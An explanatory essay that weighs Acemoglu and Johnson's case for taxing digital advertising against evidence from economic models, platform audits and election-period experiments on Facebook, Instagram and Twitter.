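# Advertising-funded social media as a warning for AI: the argument of Acemoglu and Johnson

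## The argument and the tax it leads to

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Johnson is a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and in 2024 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for work on political institutions and growth. Since 2023 they have argued that social media went wrong because it makes its money by selling targeted advertising, and that artificial intelligence (AI) will go wrong in the same way if advertising pays for it too. They want governments to tax digital advertising so heavily that companies look for another source of income.

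The argument belongs to Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gained from new technology over the past thousand years. Its main claim is that the direction of technology is not fixed in advance. Companies can build machines that replace workers or make them more productive, and media that inform people or manipulate them. Whoever holds power makes the choice, usually to suit themselves, unless unions, voters or governments push back. The economist Joshua Gans points out in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that businesses often reply that competition leaves them no choice. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that companies chose differently in places where labour had more power. *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, a text adapted from their book, offers HIV research as a hopeful example. Such research was scarce in the late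 1980s. Then activists changed how the public saw the patients, funding increased, and by the late 1990s doctors had drugs that slowed the disease.

In the advertising-funded model, a service is free to users and the company earns its money by selling advertisers access to those users. Targeted advertising means ads that the company chooses for each person using data about that person. Engagement is user activity that a platform can count, such as time spent, clicks, shares and replies. Feed ranking is the algorithm that determines which posts a user sees and in what order. A filter bubble is a pattern of sharing in which people see only what like-minded people post. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is false.

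Polarization can mean issue polarization, which is the distance between people's positions on policy, or affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the other party. Acemoglu and Johnson mostly write "polarization" without saying which they mean. Since they write so much about rage, they probably mean affective polarization at least as often as issue polarization.

### The argument in five steps

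The authors do not number their premises, but their texts together give this argument:

1. A platform that sells advertising earns more when its users are more engaged and when it has more data about them.
2. Emotionally charged content, including false content, raises engagement, so platforms promote it.
3. This has damaged democratic debate.
4. AI makes targeting and manipulation cheaper and more profitable.
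5. So AI under the same business model will repeat the harm and enlarge it.

The argument's first premise is close to a description of the business. Acemoglu (2023) explained it most plainly in *Written Testimony* for a US Senate committee: digital ads bring in more money when people visit a platform more often and engage with it more intensively. The company also needs data about its users, because it cannot aim an ad at someone it knows nothing about.

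The second premise combines two claims, that users respond to provocation and that companies have noticed. Acemoglu adds that envy and insecurity provoke teenagers, while extremist or sensational material provokes people who follow politics. He and Johnson also include disinformation among these provocations in a March 2023 newspaper essay, which ran in the Taipei Times and, as *How to fix the platform economy*, in Diplomatic Courier.

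A year later, Acemoglu and Johnson's *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024) gave an example from YouTube. In 2015 YouTube asked Google Brain, an AI team at its parent company, to improve its recommendations, and one of the researchers later told a conference that the new system could lead users somewhere new instead of offering them familiar videos. Acemoglu and Johnson read this as a boast about changing behaviour to sell ads. The remark is weak evidence for that, because it shows that YouTube could change what people watched, but not where the system led them or whether a YouTube funded by subscriptions would have acted differently. Acemoglu has also worked on formal models of the question, which give the second premise firmer support than the anecdote does.

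The third premise depends on an idea of what undamaged debate would look like, which Acemoglu and Johnson take from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He described a "public sphere" in which people of any rank can join in arguments about matters of general interest, as they supposedly did in British coffeehouses. They argue that social media has instead created separate realities online, where extremists are the loudest and compromise counts as betrayal. They also cite Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar and a study of Donald Trump's anti-Muslim tweets.

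Acemoglu's own statements are less clear about how much of the blame falls on social media. He told the senators that researchers still do not know much about its effects on whole political systems, and that the evidence "suggests" a contribution to polarization. In the same testimony he reported that American regions hit hard by Chinese imports or industrial robots had polarized more than others. His later book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026), puts more weight on economic causes. According to Dizikes (2026), in *Retooling to help democracy revive*, its main story is that industry declined, an earnings gap opened between people with and without college degrees, and politics split along the same line. Social media and AI "complicate" the picture. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Acemoglu for a diagnosis of the crisis, he began with automation and went on to the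 educated elite. Acemoglu's current version of the third premise seems to be that social media is one cause among several and probably not the largest. That is enough to justify a policy, though it is a reason to expect less from that policy.

On the fourth premise, Acemoglu expects AI to let platforms analyze more data and find particular people's weaknesses, though he concedes that the evidence is "not conclusive". Acemoglu and Johnson add in 2024 that generative AI, which writes text and makes images, will create many new ways to provoke outrage. A platform could gain from either the better targeting or the new sources of outrage alone.

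### Two predictions about AI

The conclusion contains two predictions. The first is that AI will strengthen existing advertising-funded platforms through sharper targeting, more effective feed ranking and a larger supply of provocative posts. The second is that AI products, especially chatbots, will themselves come to depend on advertising. Either could come true without the other. For example, AI could strengthen Facebook even if every chatbot charged a monthly fee.

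Acemoglu and Johnson mostly argue that AI will increase the influence technology companies already have over their users. In their Taipei Times essay, they wrote that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, could only strengthen the hold of the big technology companies on "impressionable minds". Acemoglu similarly told the Senate that generative AI would amplify the manipulative powers of digital platforms.

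Acemoglu and Johnson spend a few sentences on the second prediction in their 2024 essay but do not develop it. They call digital ads an obvious way to build an "AI-powered influencer platform" and give Microsoft as an example. Microsoft and its partner OpenAI might use generative AI to gain ground in search, or Microsoft might bring new forms of recommendation and manipulation into video games. The forecast deserves some credit because they made it well before OpenAI began to sell ads in ChatGPT.

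Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) make neither prediction in *Big Tech is bad. Big AI will be worse*, an essay for the *New York Times*. They worry there about concentration, because Microsoft and Google were pulling ahead in AI and people were starting to accept a single answer from a machine instead of comparing sources. That would be a danger whoever paid for the machine.

The four premises fit the first prediction better than the second. Premises 1 to 3 describe companies that rank other people's posts, and a chatbot has no feed of posts to rank. The argument extends to an ad-funded chatbot only if its owner would profit from holding users' attention or swaying their choices, and if the chatbot could do this through its answers. Both assumptions are plausible, but Acemoglu and Johnson do not argue for either.

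### Why a tax, and how it would work

Acemoglu and Johnson think that more competition, economists' usual remedy for a dominant company, would fail here because competitors would share the business model that causes the problem. If Meta were split into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, three companies would be selling attention instead of one. If the argument's second premise is right, competition might even make them try harder to capture it.

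This was a change of emphasis. In March 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson had asked for both a tax on digital advertising and the break-up of the largest platforms, with a right for users to carry their social network from one platform to another. Three months later, in the *New York Times* essay, they proposed higher tax rates on larger profits so that shareholders would press the largest companies to split. In 2024 they still complained that a few companies dominate the industry, but they had given up the idea that breaking companies up would by itself cure misinformation and extremism.

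As a remedy, Acemoglu and Johnson propose a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue, starting when a company's revenue from digital ads passes $500 million a year. It would apply at first to revenue earned in the United States. They chose to tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can too easily move profits to tax havens. Subscriptions and pay-per-view would be exempt, as would a service such as Substack, which offers some writing free and without ads and charges for the rest. Newspapers' digital ads would not be exempt. The proposal is modeled on the cigarette tax. About 45% of American adults smoked cigarettes at the peak, and about 11% do now.

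Suppose a platform earns $2 billion a year from ads in the United States, and the first $500 million is free of tax. The company owes half of the remaining $1.5 billion, or $750 million, and keeps $1.25 billion. Switching to subscriptions is now worthwhile if they bring in more than $1.25 billion, rather than more than $2 billion. If the platform has 50 million American users and could charge $5 a month, it would need about 33 million subscribers without the tax, or two-thirds of its users. With the tax it would need about 21 million, or 42%, which is still a lot of people to persuade.

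The tax mainly affects whether a company switches away from advertising. A company that stays with advertising keeps half of every further dollar it earns from ads, so it still makes more money by getting more attention. It may spend less on getting that attention, since each dollar it spends now earns half as much. But the tax gives it no reason to rank posts differently.

Paul Romer, another Nobel laureate in economics, proposed a digital ad tax before Acemoglu and Johnson did. Unlike theirs, his is graduated. The rate is zero on the first $5 billion of US ad revenue and rises in brackets to more than 70% on revenue above $60 billion. Romer wants to push companies toward subscriptions, but also to give the largest ones a financial reason to split up, because he most fears the political power of very large firms.

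| US digital ad revenue | Tax under Romer | Tax under Acemoglu and Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| One company with $2 billion | $0 | $0.75 billion |
| One company with $60 billion | about $22 billion | $29.75 billion |
| Two companies with $30 billion each | about $10 billion in all | $29.5 billion in all |

A company with $60 billion in ad revenue would save $12 billion a year by splitting in half under Romer's schedule, but only $250 million under the flat tax, which would barely cover the legal fees. Romer is not concerned with the $2 billion platform, but Acemoglu and Johnson think small platforms can do the same damage as big ones.

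Acemoglu and Johnson write that the point of the tax is "not to raise revenues" but to change the business model. That October, however, Johnson told Le Moel (2024), in *Are tech billionaires hijacking our future?*, that the tax would bring the United States about $200 billion, some of which could go to mental health. The two statements are in tension, since a tax that drives companies out of advertising collects less and less.

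The $200 billion figure also looks too high. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) puts the US ad sales of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon at about $250 billion in 2025, or 56% of all American advertising. A 50% tax on those sales would raise $125 billion. Raising $200 billion would require $400 billion of taxable revenue, and ITEP's figures imply that all US advertising, including billboards and television, came to about $450 billion. Perhaps Johnson was counting ads shown abroad.

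### Objections

Platforms might pass the tax on. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* (2025) gives the example of a local restaurant that ends up paying more for its ads while the platform carries on as before. ITEP, which favours taxing advertising, also expects the cost to fall on some mixture of advertisers, platforms and users. This is a fair objection on the restaurant's behalf, but the tax would still have an effect, because businesses would buy fewer ads at higher prices and subscriptions would gain ground. Acemoglu and Johnson would add that much advertising is an arms race, in which each business spends to drown out the others. They grant that some ads tell people about new products, so a newly opened restaurant would have good reason to complain.

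A tax on revenue is also much harsher than its rate suggests. Brookings repeats a calculation by the Tax Foundation, a think tank, that a company making $15 of profit on $100 of revenue would lose a fifth of its profit to a 3% tax. At 50%, the same company would owe $50 on each $100 above the threshold and make a loss. Even Meta, whose operating margin the trade site PPC Land puts at 40 to 48% for most of recent years, would struggle to make a profit on its American ads unless it cut costs or raised prices. Romer defends his own version by saying that a $22 billion bill in 2021 would only have taken Google and Facebook back to about what they received in 2018. He adds that the whole purpose is for companies to avoid the tax. Acemoglu and Johnson can say that too, but with their rate and threshold they are betting that companies of quite ordinary size can find paying customers.

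Some people would also be unwilling or unable to pay. Romer points out that customers already pay for Netflix, Duolingo and Substack, and Acemoglu mentions Wikipedia, which runs on donations. These cases prove that a digital service can survive without ads, but not that a social network could keep its poorer users, and a network loses value for everyone when people leave it. A free basic tier without ads would help, and Acemoglu and Johnson's tax allows for one, though someone has to cover its cost.

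Subscriptions might not cure the problem. Acemoglu and Johnson say that subscription income depends on lasting quality, but people cancel what they do not use, so a subscription company also watches engagement. It has less reason to increase engagement than an ad-funded company does, because a fourth hour of scrolling sells more ads but adds nothing to a monthly fee.

### Where such taxes stand in 2026

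No government has tried a rate close to 50%. Maryland passed the first American state tax aimed at digital advertising in 2021, after Romer testified for the bill, according to *Digital Advertising Taxes After Romer*. Its rates ran from 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue, and by October 2025 it had raised $418 million. On August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court struck it down and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV. According to ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026), the court found that the tax violated the US Constitution and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that forbids states to tax online commerce if they don't tax similar offline services. Bramwell (2026) reported in September that the state is appealing, in *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet*.

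Washington State extended its sales tax to most advertising in 2025, Utah now applies its 4.7% sales tax to targeted ads, and Chicago charges social media companies 50 cents a month for each active user. Companies have sued over the Washington and Chicago taxes. The Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts only states and cities, so it would not apply to a federal tax of the kind that Acemoglu and Johnson want. Romer sees no constitutional bar to a federal tax either, though Congress might have to consider the Maryland court's free-speech reasoning.

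Britain, France, Italy, Spain and others levy digital services taxes, usually of 2 or 3%, on revenue from advertising and some other online business. Acemoglu and Johnson had hoped that foreign governments would be eager to join in, since the cost would fall mostly on American companies. The American government objects for the same reason. Canada dropped its planned tax after President Trump broke off trade talks. In June 2026 Trump threatened any country that levies such a tax with an immediate 100% tariff (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*), and by August Britain was hinting that it might reconsider (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). None of these taxes is a test of Acemoglu and Johnson's idea, because a platform that keeps at least 90 cents of every ad dollar has little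 reason to change its business.

### Rules for the feed

On the day of the Maryland ruling, Bloomberg published an interview in which Acemoglu proposed a different remedy, rules for algorithms. The rule he thinks would work is a return to the days of Myspace, an early social network, when no algorithm picked what people saw. PPC Land quotes the interview at length. He said Facebook would survive as a place to see posts from friends and from news sources that users trust, but TikTok would not, because ranking is its product. He answered the objection that this restricts speech by saying, "I don't think free speech extends to algorithms." He accepted that the change would alter the companies' finances, but he did not say how anyone would enforce it or what would happen to the auctions that pick ads, which are also ranking systems.

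The tax and the feed rule both address the argument's second premise. The tax would remove much of a company's reason to promote inflammatory posts, while the rule would leave that reason in place but take away the means, whether the company relies on ads or subscriptions. For social media, the rule is more direct and does not depend on whether users will pay. It would not affect a chatbot that sells advertising, because there is no feed to unrank, but the tax would apply once the chatbot's owner had more than $500 million in American ad revenue.

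## Does advertising make platforms favour harmful content?

Both remedies make sense only if Acemoglu and Johnson are right that selling ads pushes platforms toward provocative and false posts. For that to be true, a company that sells ads must care more about engagement than it otherwise would, and ranking posts by engagement must favour harmful ones. Acemoglu and several co-authors have built two formal models of online platforms. One shows how a platform that wants engagement could spread misinformation, and the other shows why a platform might choose ads over subscriptions. Neither model covers every step from selling ads to spreading misinformation.

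### Why a platform might build a filter bubble

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, imagine users passing around a news article. The article takes a left-wing or a right-wing view, and everyone can tell how reliable such articles generally are, but nobody knows whether this one is true. A user who receives it can share it, ignore it or call it out as false. Ignoring it pays nothing. Calling it out takes some effort and pays off only if the article really is misinformation. The payoff from sharing is

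(*u* if the article is true, −*c* if it is misinformation) + *κS* − *dD*

where *S* is the number of the user's contacts who share the article in turn and *D* is the number who call it out. The other letters are positive numbers for how much the user cares about each outcome. So people like to share things that are true and popular, and they worry about embarrassment.

Users also find an article more believable when it agrees with them. Suppose a right-wing article comes from a source that is truthful half the time. Truthful articles support the correct side 80% of the time, and misinformation does so 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader who was already 90% sure that the right-wing view is correct will give the article a 64% chance of being truthful. A reader who was only 10% sure will give it 31%. Both reason correctly from their prior beliefs, but the first may well share the article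 and the second may call it out as misinformation.

For each article, the platform chooses who sees it first and who can pass it to whom, and it wants as many users as possible to share it. If it groups like-minded people together, they share more freely because few of their contacts will object, but the article never reaches anybody else. That lost audience is small for an unreliable article, since sceptical readers would have stopped it anyway, and large for a reliable one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the most profitable network is always one of two extremes, provided that the platform can identify its users' politics closely enough. The platform separates left and right completely, creating a filter bubble, if the article's reliability is below a certain threshold, and connects everyone if it is above. The threshold is higher when users are already polarized or the subject is divisive,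 so a divided society gets more filter bubbles.

A filter bubble does not always move the two sides further apart. In the example, if the source were truthful less than a quarter of the time, its right-wing article would not move a rational reader to the right, because misinformation usually supports the wrong side. A very reliable article does persuade people, but the platform shows it to both sides and both move in the same direction. Positions move apart only when an article is reliable enough to persuade but falls below the platform's threshold for showing it to both sides. If a source that is truthful half the time falls in that range, the right-wing reader goes from 90% to 93% sure, while the left-wing reader never sees the article and stays at 10%. A similar left-wing article would take the left-wing reader down to 7%. This is issue polarization, and nothing in the model makes users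 dislike each other.

The result depends on what the platform counts as engagement. In the model only shares count, so the platform gains nothing from an angry reply. If angry replies counted too, the platform would have a reason to show an unreliable right-wing article to left-wing users, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. The result also assumes that the platform is indifferent to the truth, which Acemoglu and colleagues think describes companies better before the public backlash over misinformation than after it. The model's users are fully rational, which makes the spread of misinformation a more striking result but leaves out most of the rage that Acemoglu and Johnson write about in their essays.

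Advertising hardly appears in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform maximizes engagement and give ad revenue as the reason, so a subscription service with the same goal would create the same filter bubbles. The model is also hard to turn into a practical fix. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the algorithm on X (formerly Twitter), criticizes models of this type for treating the algorithm as an abstract policy, which leaves it unclear which part of a real recommendation system spreads misinformation.

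### Why a platform might choose ads

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) presents the other model, in which a platform offers entertainment and shows ads for a product that suits only some users. An ad gives each user a good or bad signal about the product. Sophisticated users know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good, while naive users underestimate this, perhaps because they do not realize how closely the company has matched the ad to their personal data.

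Suppose the product suits 50 out of 100 users. The ad gives a good signal to 80% of those 50 and to 40% of the other 50, but naive users believe that only 10% of the other 50 get one. Then 40 users who suit the product and 20 who don't get a good signal. A sophisticated user with a good signal therefore puts the chance that the product suits them at 40 in 60. A naive user thinks that only 5 unsuited users would get a good signal, and so puts the chance at 40 in 45.

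| User | Belief after a good signal | Belief after a bad signal | Average belief after seeing the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 67% | 25% | 50% |
| Naive | 89% | 18% | about 61% |

The averages use the signals people get, which are good for 60 users and bad for 40. The average for sophisticated users stays at 50%. The ad helps them choose, but the seller loses as much from those who don't like the product as it gains from those who do, so it will not pay to reach them. Naive users buy more on average, and the seller pays the platform for that increase. The gains and losses from sophisticated users cancel exactly only because the model's demand curve is a straight line. With a differently shaped curve, ads could raise or lower sales to them too.

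Naive users overrate the information in ads, so they put up with more of them. The platform adds ads until naive users are barely willing to stay. Sophisticated users leave, or buy an ad-free subscription if the platform offers one. The seller responds to the extra demand by raising the product's price, which everyone pays, including people who never saw an ad. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. The platform is also more likely to choose advertising when ads more often make unsuitable products look good.

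Competition helps less than one would expect. Ads let two companies selling identical products charge more, instead of undercutting each other until the price falls to cost, because some users get a good signal about only one of the products and no longer see the two as identical. Competition between platforms drives subscription fees down to zero, which leaves ads as the only way to make money. Competing platforms show naive users fewer ads than a monopolist would, but each ad is just as misleading. Experience helps a little more, because naive users who buy a disappointing product can become sophisticated, which makes heavy advertising less profitable. However, Acemoglu and colleagues find the same overall pattern if new users arrive fast enough.

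The model supports a tax on ad revenue only if the tax is high enough, and the proof does not establish whether 50% would be. The model also does not support the claim that ads lead to harmful posts, because the platform's content is fixed in it. Acemoglu and colleagues leave it to future research whether advertising makes content more addictive or provocative. They argue that advertising harms shoppers, which is a different complaint from the one about democracy.

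In *Comment*, a response to the 2024 version of the model, the political scientist Joshua Tucker asked why more ads with the same information should inform people better. In the 2025 version, users learn nothing new from a repeated ad, and a heavier ad load matters because more users see the ad at least once. Tucker also asked why sophisticated users would pay to avoid ads that they could learn from or ignore. In the model, they pay because ads use up their time. This is convincing for a video that users cannot skip, but less so for a sponsored post that they can scroll past.

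Tucker's objection about social networks is harder to answer. The model fits a streaming service like Netflix better, because customers there do not make the programmes. On a social network, users supply the content and attract each other, and on TikTok some of them are also the advertisers. If Facebook showed so many ads that sophisticated users left, it would also lose their posts and some of their friends. The model omits this reason for a social network to limit ads.

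Another recent model, Chen's *A Model of the Attention Economy* (2026), treats ads more favourably. Consumers know of only some of the companies that could serve them, so ads help them find others, and platforms invest in free services to attract an audience for the ads. The quality of those services can be too low or too high. Whether ad funding is bad for users therefore depends a good deal on whether ads mostly inform or mislead people, which is an empirical question.

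### Facebook with and without ads

For years, Facebook has shown no ads to a small random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared this group with ordinary users nine years into the experiment. They measured how much money people would need to give up Facebook, using real offers to give them a reason to answer honestly. Among 53,083 users, the amount did not differ significantly between those who saw ads and those who did not. In an earlier version (2024), they put the median value of Facebook at $31.95 a month and calculated that they could have detected a difference of $3.18. Either ads bother people very little, or the annoyance and the benefits roughly cancel out.

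Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the main costs of ads may be market-wide. This is a reasonable point about prices. If advertising makes running shoes more expensive, users who see no ads pay more too, so comparing the two groups will not reveal the increase. Naive users would also be unlikely to value Facebook less because of ads they trust. But Acemoglu and colleagues also read the experiment as a sign that ads "are indeed costly to users", which it cannot support because it found no difference between the groups.

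The experiment also fits badly with the simplest version of their model, in which the platform adds ads until naive users hardly care whether they stay. Facebook's users valued it at about $32 a month, and seeing ads made no detectable difference to that value. Facebook could apparently have shown them many more ads. It may have held back because of competition from other platforms or because it worried about losing their posts.

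The experiment does little to settle Acemoglu and Johnson's larger argument. The users without ads still had a feed that Facebook had built for engagement, full of posts by people who did see ads, and Facebook still made its money from everyone else. If ad funding gives Facebook a reason to promote outrage, both groups were exposed to it. Testing the business model would require changing how the whole network makes its money.

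### What ranking by engagement selects

The evidence is better on whether ranking by engagement favours harmful posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

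The tweets that the algorithm picked were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it was holding their attention partly with political material they said they did not want.

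This is good evidence for the claim in the second premise that pursuing engagement leads platforms to promote provocative content. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, partisanship and hostility fell, almost entirely because users saw less from the other side and fewer attacks on their own. So Twitter had been showing people opponents they would rather have avoided, probably because its algorithm tried to predict about ten kinds of engagement, including replies, and people reply to things that annoy them. This fits the essays better than the sharing model, since a platform that built filter bubbles would have hidden those opponents.

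The audit covers two weeks, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues did not measure misinformation, and they left ads out of the data. Their results on how Twitter ranked tweets cannot show whether it would have ranked them differently with another source of income.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that ranking is not the underlying cause of these problems either. They simulated a social network of 500 users, each played by a language model and given an age, politics and interests from an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow each other. The network had no ads and no owner seeking profit, yet users overwhelmingly followed members of their own party. About 10% of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also gained more followers, though the correlation was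 weak (0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg overstate the case when they describe these problems as arising without recommendation algorithms. Half of every feed in the basic version consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of ranking by engagement. In another version, they removed this ranking and showed those posts in chronological order. Attention was then spread much more evenly, and the most popular user had 56 followers instead of about 203. But users still clustered by party, and the link between extreme views and influence became stronger. These results count against Acemoglu's proposal to return to feeds without algorithms. They also conflict with the Twitter audit, in which the chronological feed was less partisan.

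The audit deserves more trust because it used real people and real tweets. A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate how partisan such people are, and Larooij and Törnberg warn against treating their findings as definitive. Simulations like theirs have passed at least one check. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared how simulated and human users responded to extra news in their feeds, and the responses went in the same direction. In that simulation, moving news to the top of the feed had a larger effect than adding more, so ranking seems to matter even if it is not the only source of trouble.

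### Services that do not depend on ads

Subscription services also seek engagement. Netflix played the next episode automatically for years before it sold any ads. Still, the incentives of ad-funded and subscription companies should differ when people spend time on things they do not value, and the political tweets in the audit look like such a case. An ad-funded company can earn money from a user who keeps scrolling while angry, whereas a subscription company risks that user deciding the service is not worth the fee. This is probably the best argument for Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that funding matters, but it is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet shown that a large social network behaved better because its users paid.

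Giving paying users what they want might cause other problems. The users in the Twitter audit wanted less anger, but they also wanted to hear less from the other side. A subscription network that gave them both could be calmer than Twitter but also more of a filter bubble.

Large services funded by subscriptions alone are also becoming rarer. Acemoglu and colleagues report that, among streaming services that offer plans with and without ads, 46% of subscriptions in 2025 were to the plan with ads. They add that a customer on such a plan can bring in as much revenue as one who pays to avoid ads, or more. These companies now share some of Facebook's reasons for wanting people to watch longer. They have less opportunity to do political damage, since they choose or commission their programmes and don't depend on what users post.

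Messaging services come closer to a network without the advertising motive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite photoshopped images that circulated during India's national elections as an example of misinformation. Many such images spread through WhatsApp groups when WhatsApp carried no ads and had no algorithm choosing what people saw. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, earns most of its money from advertising, but people did not need Meta's encouragement to forward the pictures. The sharing model also explains why they did it. A private group of like-minded people is a filter bubble its members have made themselves, and few of them will object to a picture that flatters their side.

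Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has no ads and shows posts in chronological order. A simple comparison of harmful content on Mastodon and Facebook would partly measure differences between their users, since many people joined Mastodon because they disliked the alternatives.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame both advertising and the industry's founding vision, which they call the "AI illusion", and consider the two equally important. By their account, a company that stopped selling ads but kept this vision would still have one of the two main causes of the problem.

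## Did social media increase misinformation and polarization?

Acemoglu and Johnson's third premise is that social media has damaged democratic debate. Evidence that advertising pushes platforms toward provocative and false posts would not be enough to show this, because a user may scroll past a false story, or believe it and vote exactly as before. The premise also needs evidence about how those posts change what people believe, feel and do. Some of that evidence comes from outbreaks of violence and some from experiments on tens of thousands of users.

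### Myanmar and Trump's tweets

According to Acemoglu and Johnson, Facebook was so popular in Myanmar by 2017 that people equated it with the internet. The country's military had long stoked ethnic hatred among the Buddhist majority, and hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, was common in government-controlled media. Facebook then became the main medium for organizing what the United States later called a genocide.

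This ties Facebook to the violence, but it leaves open whether Facebook's algorithm spread hatred to new people or the organizers simply used a popular network. If all they needed was a large audience, a subscription network might have served them as well. Advertising may still have mattered, because Facebook could hardly have become synonymous with the internet in a poor country if it had charged a fee. It is also hard to tell how much hatred Facebook added to what state media were already spreading.

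The evidence on Donald Trump's tweets is more rigorous. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2023) asked whether Twitter contributed to anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States, which doubled after the 2016 presidential primaries. Counties with many Twitter users differ in other ways from counties with few, so they looked for places that had more users by accident. Twitter took off in March 2007 at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas, and people who joined that month kept using it when they returned home. Their home counties still had more Twitter users years later. Similar counties whose festival fans had joined before the event did not see this increase.

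Before Trump's campaign, hate crimes followed the same trend in counties that had received the boost and in those that hadn't. After the campaign began, they rose more where Twitter was more popular. An increase of one standard deviation in Twitter use was associated with a 32% larger rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes. Müller and Schwarz found this pattern only in counties where the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization, had identified at least one hate group. This suggests that Twitter set off existing hatred more than it created new hatred.

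Müller and Schwarz then used Trump's golf habit to test whether his own tweets led to hate crimes. On the 92 days in 2017 when Trump probably played golf, he tweeted about as often as usual but mentioned Muslims more than twice as often. Hate crimes against Muslims rose after such tweets and peaked two days later. Golf should have no other connection with hate crimes, so this points to the tweets as a cause. But the data cover only one year and include only 34 tweets that mentioned Muslims negatively, and Müller and Schwarz call this part of their evidence suggestive.

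This is good evidence that Twitter made some Americans less safe, but weaker evidence against the business model. Trump's followers had chosen to see his tweets, which a chronological feed would also have shown them, and Müller and Schwarz could not identify the mechanism. Hate crime is also a poor measure of polarization, because a few violent people can commit more crimes while everyone else's opinions stay the same.

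### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta allowed a group of academics to run experiments on its platforms. Meta employees worked on the studies, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the company could not block publication.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms, which supports the claim that ranking raises engagement. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Facebook's algorithm was apparently reducing users' exposure to untrustworthy material at the time, contrary to what the argument's second premise predicts. The researchers detected no change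 in polarization or political attitudes. Acemoglu's proposal to abolish algorithmic feeds might therefore reduce the time people spend on Facebook but expose them to more misinformation.

Another experiment tested filter bubbles. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) confirmed that American users got most of what they saw from like-minded sources, though little of it was political news. The researchers cut content from such sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but their affective polarization, the extremity of their views and their belief in false claims did not measurably change. Facebook's partial filter bubble seems to have done little harm, though one as complete as the one in Acemoglu's sharing model might do more.

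In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform and compare them with users who stay. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay away for one week, so the comparison covers the other five weeks. Leaving either platform had almost no effect on issue polarization, affective polarization or turnout.

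People who left Facebook knew less about general news, but they may also have believed less online misinformation. So Facebook was probably informing and misinforming the same users. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, confirms the effect on news knowledge outside the United States.

The people in the American experiment were not typical. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. The sample excluded anyone who would not give up Facebook for $150, and Facebook may affect those people most. The timing also matters, because affective polarization among American voters reached a record high in 2020, and anyone who left Facebook that autumn could still hear about the election everywhere else. A much smaller deactivation experiment in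 2018 did reduce polarization.

Acemoglu and Johnson also worry about the ads themselves, because targeting lets advertisers play on particular people's weaknesses. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested this for political ads in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta removed every political ad for some users during the six weeks before the election. For another group on Facebook, it removed only ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters.

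Neither change had a detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or trust in the election. The experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect on either kind of polarization larger than 0.043 standard deviations, about as much as affective polarization has grown every two years, on average, since 1978. One reason is that campaigns mostly weren't trying to change anyone's mind. The average Facebook user saw 23 political ads a week, but presidential ads went mainly to each party's own supporters, and nearly half of those ads asked for donations. Allcott and colleagues point out that, because the ads were so cheap, campaigns could still have profited from an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

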